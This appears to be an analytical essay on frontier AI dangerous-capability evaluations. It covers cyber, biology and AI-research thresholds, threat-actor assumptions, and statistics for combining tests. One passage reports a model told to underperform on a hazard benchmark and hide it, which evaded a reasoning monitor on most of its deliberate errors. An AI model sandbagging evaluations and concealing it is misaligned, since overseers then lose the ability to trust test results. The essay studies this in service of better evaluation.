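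OpenAI reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 vulnerability challenges, against 34 for Sol, but no attack succeeded on a fully hardened target. These results are compatible with OpenAI's own, because Irregular tested different targets without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. One verified success shows that a capability exists, even if another team's attempts fail. It is less clear whether the evidence covers "many" systems, as the threshold requires. The detailed evidence concerns one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI doesn't say how many systems would be enough.

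OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. High means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The table shows the four tests for this level and the mark OpenAI set for each. Three marks are the 80th percentile of expert scores, and the fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the experts' consensus score.

| Test | Mark | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right |
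|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four marks if refusals count as wrong and three if they count as right. OpenAI uses the second count because it gives an upper bound on ability. The difference comes from the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, where the two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Leaving out those 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra still passes that test.

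OpenAI calls the High verdict precautionary and says that laboratory trials may change it. It also thinks two of the three tests that Astra passed may be saturated. To test for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which models predict the results of experiments. Astra scored below the passing mark on all four. OpenAI admits that three of these marks were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

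### Anthropic's verdicts, and what later models inherited

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting CB-1 but judged that it didn't meet CB-2.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had cautiously placed in this category. Anthropic said of one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold. Opus 5.5 therefore has strong safeguards as a precaution, although no test has shown that it passes the threshold.

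On Anthropic's CB-2 evaluations, Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1, and the judgment of expert red-teamers was decisive. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after reading only the abstract, and made errors that a user without the right expertise didn't notice. In AI research, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, below the 85% that Anthropic expects from a model able to replace its researchers.

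Anthropic then used the verdict on Opus 5.5 to assess later models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is below the higher thresholds because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 on Anthropic's combined capability index, and Opus 5.5 scores 169.12. This approach saves work, but if the experts were wrong about Opus 5.5, the verdict on Sonnet 5.5 also loses much of its support.

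A model that is weaker on "most tests" can still be stronger on some. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because it struggled to design new sequences and to complete long research tasks. The comparison was more convincing for an earlier model, Sonnet 5, because Anthropic found it less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research.

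### Do the results support the conclusions?

A common criticism in 2025 was that developers published test scores and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the scores supported the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it just below the danger threshold and didn't say what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

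Critics also accused developers of testing their models poorly. When outsiders repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better set-up, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. One sceptical response was that companies have little reason to publish the result that would change their minds.

The 2026 reports partly address this. OpenAI now gives a pass mark for each of its biology tests and explains where it came from, and Anthropic gives one for AI research. But the reports mostly lack a rule for combining results. OpenAI doesn't say whether passing two of the four tests would have been enough to classify Astra as High. Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts depend on the judgement of a small number of experts. Outside reviewers agreed with the Mythos 5.1 verdict but thought it might rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

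Developers could state in advance which results would change their verdicts, even if they have some reason to rely on judgement and withhold some details. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessments combine scores with expert judgement and wider context, which no simple formula could replace. OpenAI withholds details of its threat scenarios because they could help attackers.

### Different assumed attackers

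Two developers can both use "uplift" to mean help for different kinds of people. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that results are comparable only if evaluators state which kind of attacker they have in mind. He proposes that evaluators describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

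An invented example shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. The figures are success rates on a task.

| Attacker | No model | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Expert | 60% | 63% | 80% |

Model A helps novices more than model B does, but B helps experts more. If A's developer tests novices and B's tests experts, the published ratios are 4.0 and 1.3, and A appears far more dangerous. If both developers tested experts, B would appear more dangerous.

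Zhang makes an argument but does not measure how often this happens. Some such results can probably still be compared, because a model that helps every kind of attacker more than another model does would rank higher whichever attacker the evaluator chose. But how much a model adds depends on what people already have, as the computer-based biology trial showed.

The attacker a threshold assumes can also change within one company's framework. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a specialist is harder than helping a team that already has one. Anthropic later said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly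 help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. That placement would have been harder to defend under the old wording, so verdicts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

### Can risk domains be ranked?

The biology trials produced an odds ratio, AISI reports cyber ability in minutes or hours, and Anthropic's AI research result is 29 points short of a mark. These units can't be converted into one another. Expressing each result as a share of the way to its mark doesn't solve the problem, because the share depends on where the scale starts. On one of OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests, Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, which is 88% of the way from zero. Measured from the 0.288 that a simple baseline program scores, Astra is only 77% of the way.

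Astra's threshold verdicts are Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. These verdicts are useful for showing which safeguards OpenAI needs now. They can't be used to rank the domains by danger, because OpenAI defined the levels separately for each domain and nothing ensures that the same level means equal harm in two domains.

PropensityBench used one design in every domain, so its scores are in the same units, but its ranking of domains doesn't measure how much harm would result in each.

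A ranking by danger would need a common unit of harm:

expected extra harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × damage per success.

Current tests can't supply the numbers needed for a firm ranking of risk domains by expected damage. Suppose a model raises the success rate of 1,000 cyberattacks a year by 2 percentage points, and each success costs $10 million. The expected extra damage is $200 million. Suppose the model also raises the chance that one biological attack succeeds by 0.1 percentage points, and success would cost $1 trillion. The expected extra damage is then $1 billion, so biology ranks first. If the true rise is 0.01 points, the figure is $100 million and cyber ranks first. No feasible human trial could distinguish between these two increases. Evaluators can still use such a calculation to see which assumptions matter.

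### Three alarms and three steps

Disagreement between tests also raises the question of what to do when only some of them sound an alarm. Suppose three tests each catch a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss a dangerous model with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so acting on any alarm catches 97.3%. All three stay silent on a safe model with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1% of safe models set off at least one alarm. For a majority rule, the chances are

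3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784 for a dangerous model, and

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 for a safe one.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Act on two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| Act only if all three agree | 34.3% | 0.1% |
| Any of these rules, if the tests always give the same result | 70% | 10% |

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Among 100 models of which 10 are dangerous, acting on any alarm catches about 2 more dangerous models than the majority rule, but also flags about 22 more safe ones. Acting on any alarm is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if an alarm only leads to a more thorough test.

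Using several tests doesn't help if they all fail together. This could happen if they share a judge or filter, or if a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately answered wrongly. Astra was following instructions, but a model that did this unprompted could get past all three tests at once.

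A weak correlation doesn't mean that the tests are bad. In the example with 10 dangerous models out of 100 and independent errors, each test flags 16% of models and any two tests both flag 5.8%. Their results therefore correlate at only

(0.058 − 0.16²) / (0.16 × 0.84) = 0.24.

That is about the same as the average for the persuasion tests, although it describes pass-or-fail results, not rankings. Useless tests can also correlate at 0.24 if they share a bias, so evaluators need other evidence, such as results on models known to have or lack the skill.

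All this assumes that every test measures the same danger, but the tests may cover successive steps of an attack, such as finding a weakness, breaking in and spreading through a network. If an attacker needs the model's help with every step, a model that can do only two of them isn't enough for the attack to succeed. The next table uses the same error rates, but each test now detects only whether the model can do one particular step.

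| Steps the model can do | Any alarm | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| One | 75.7% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| Two | 91.9% | 53.2% | 4.9% |
| Three | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

Acting on a single alarm now flags nearly every model that can do two steps, and acting on a majority flags more than half of them. Requiring all three alarms avoids this but misses about two-thirds of the models that can do every step. No voting rule solves both problems, so the tests must improve. For the all-three rule to catch 70% of dangerous models, each test has to catch about 89%.

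Clearing a model takes the least work when testers can reliably show that it can't do one essential step, which is the reasoning behind a bottleneck assessment. But this works only if the attacker can't do that step alone, pay someone else to do it, or use another model. If the attacker is an expert who needs help with just one step, any alarming test result on that step matters. The right way to combine tests therefore depends on the assumed attacker.

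### Breadth, cost and reporting

Every domain where severe harm is plausible needs its own assessment, since Astra's three verdicts show that a model's level in one domain doesn't determine its level in another. Within a domain, adding a test in a different format is usually more useful than adding another of the same kind. The evidence for this comes from tests of bias and harmful compliance, and is fairly good but indirect. Where an attack has several stages, evaluators should test each one, because the chemistry and biology profile showed that testing a model's knowledge can't replace testing its resistance.

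Evaluators should start with benchmarks that take few resources to run, because these are reliable enough to show that models far behind the frontier lack dangerous capabilities. In biology, few recent models are weak enough to be cleared this way.

Automated attacks are cheap enough to repeat more often than AISI does. At $85 an attempt, the 42 attempts needed to distinguish a 30% completion rate from a 60% one on The Last Ones would cost about $3,600 per model. But the laboratory trial involved almost 24,000 scheduled participant-hours and still had little chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Developers would therefore learn more from a few large human trials than from many small ones.

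For reporting, the comparisons support the following:

- Give scores with refusals counted as wrong, counted as right and left out, and list filter blocks separately. This has the strongest support, because refusals changed rankings or verdicts in persuasion, chemistry and biology.
- Give the number of runs, the budget, the scaffold and the treatment of cheating. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and the studies of scaffolds show how much these can matter.
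- State the assumed attacker and the rule for combining tests before seeing the results. The support here is mostly logical, since nobody has measured how much it improves decisions.
- Date the test and repeat it after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' refusal scores stayed flat for a month, but the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.
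- When replacing a test, run the old and new versions on the same model. OpenAI did this with two biology tests it was retiring. The need will recur, because the GPT-6.2 system card already includes further exploratory tests, as Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes. One of them uses only 21 experimental results, too few to detect small differences between models.
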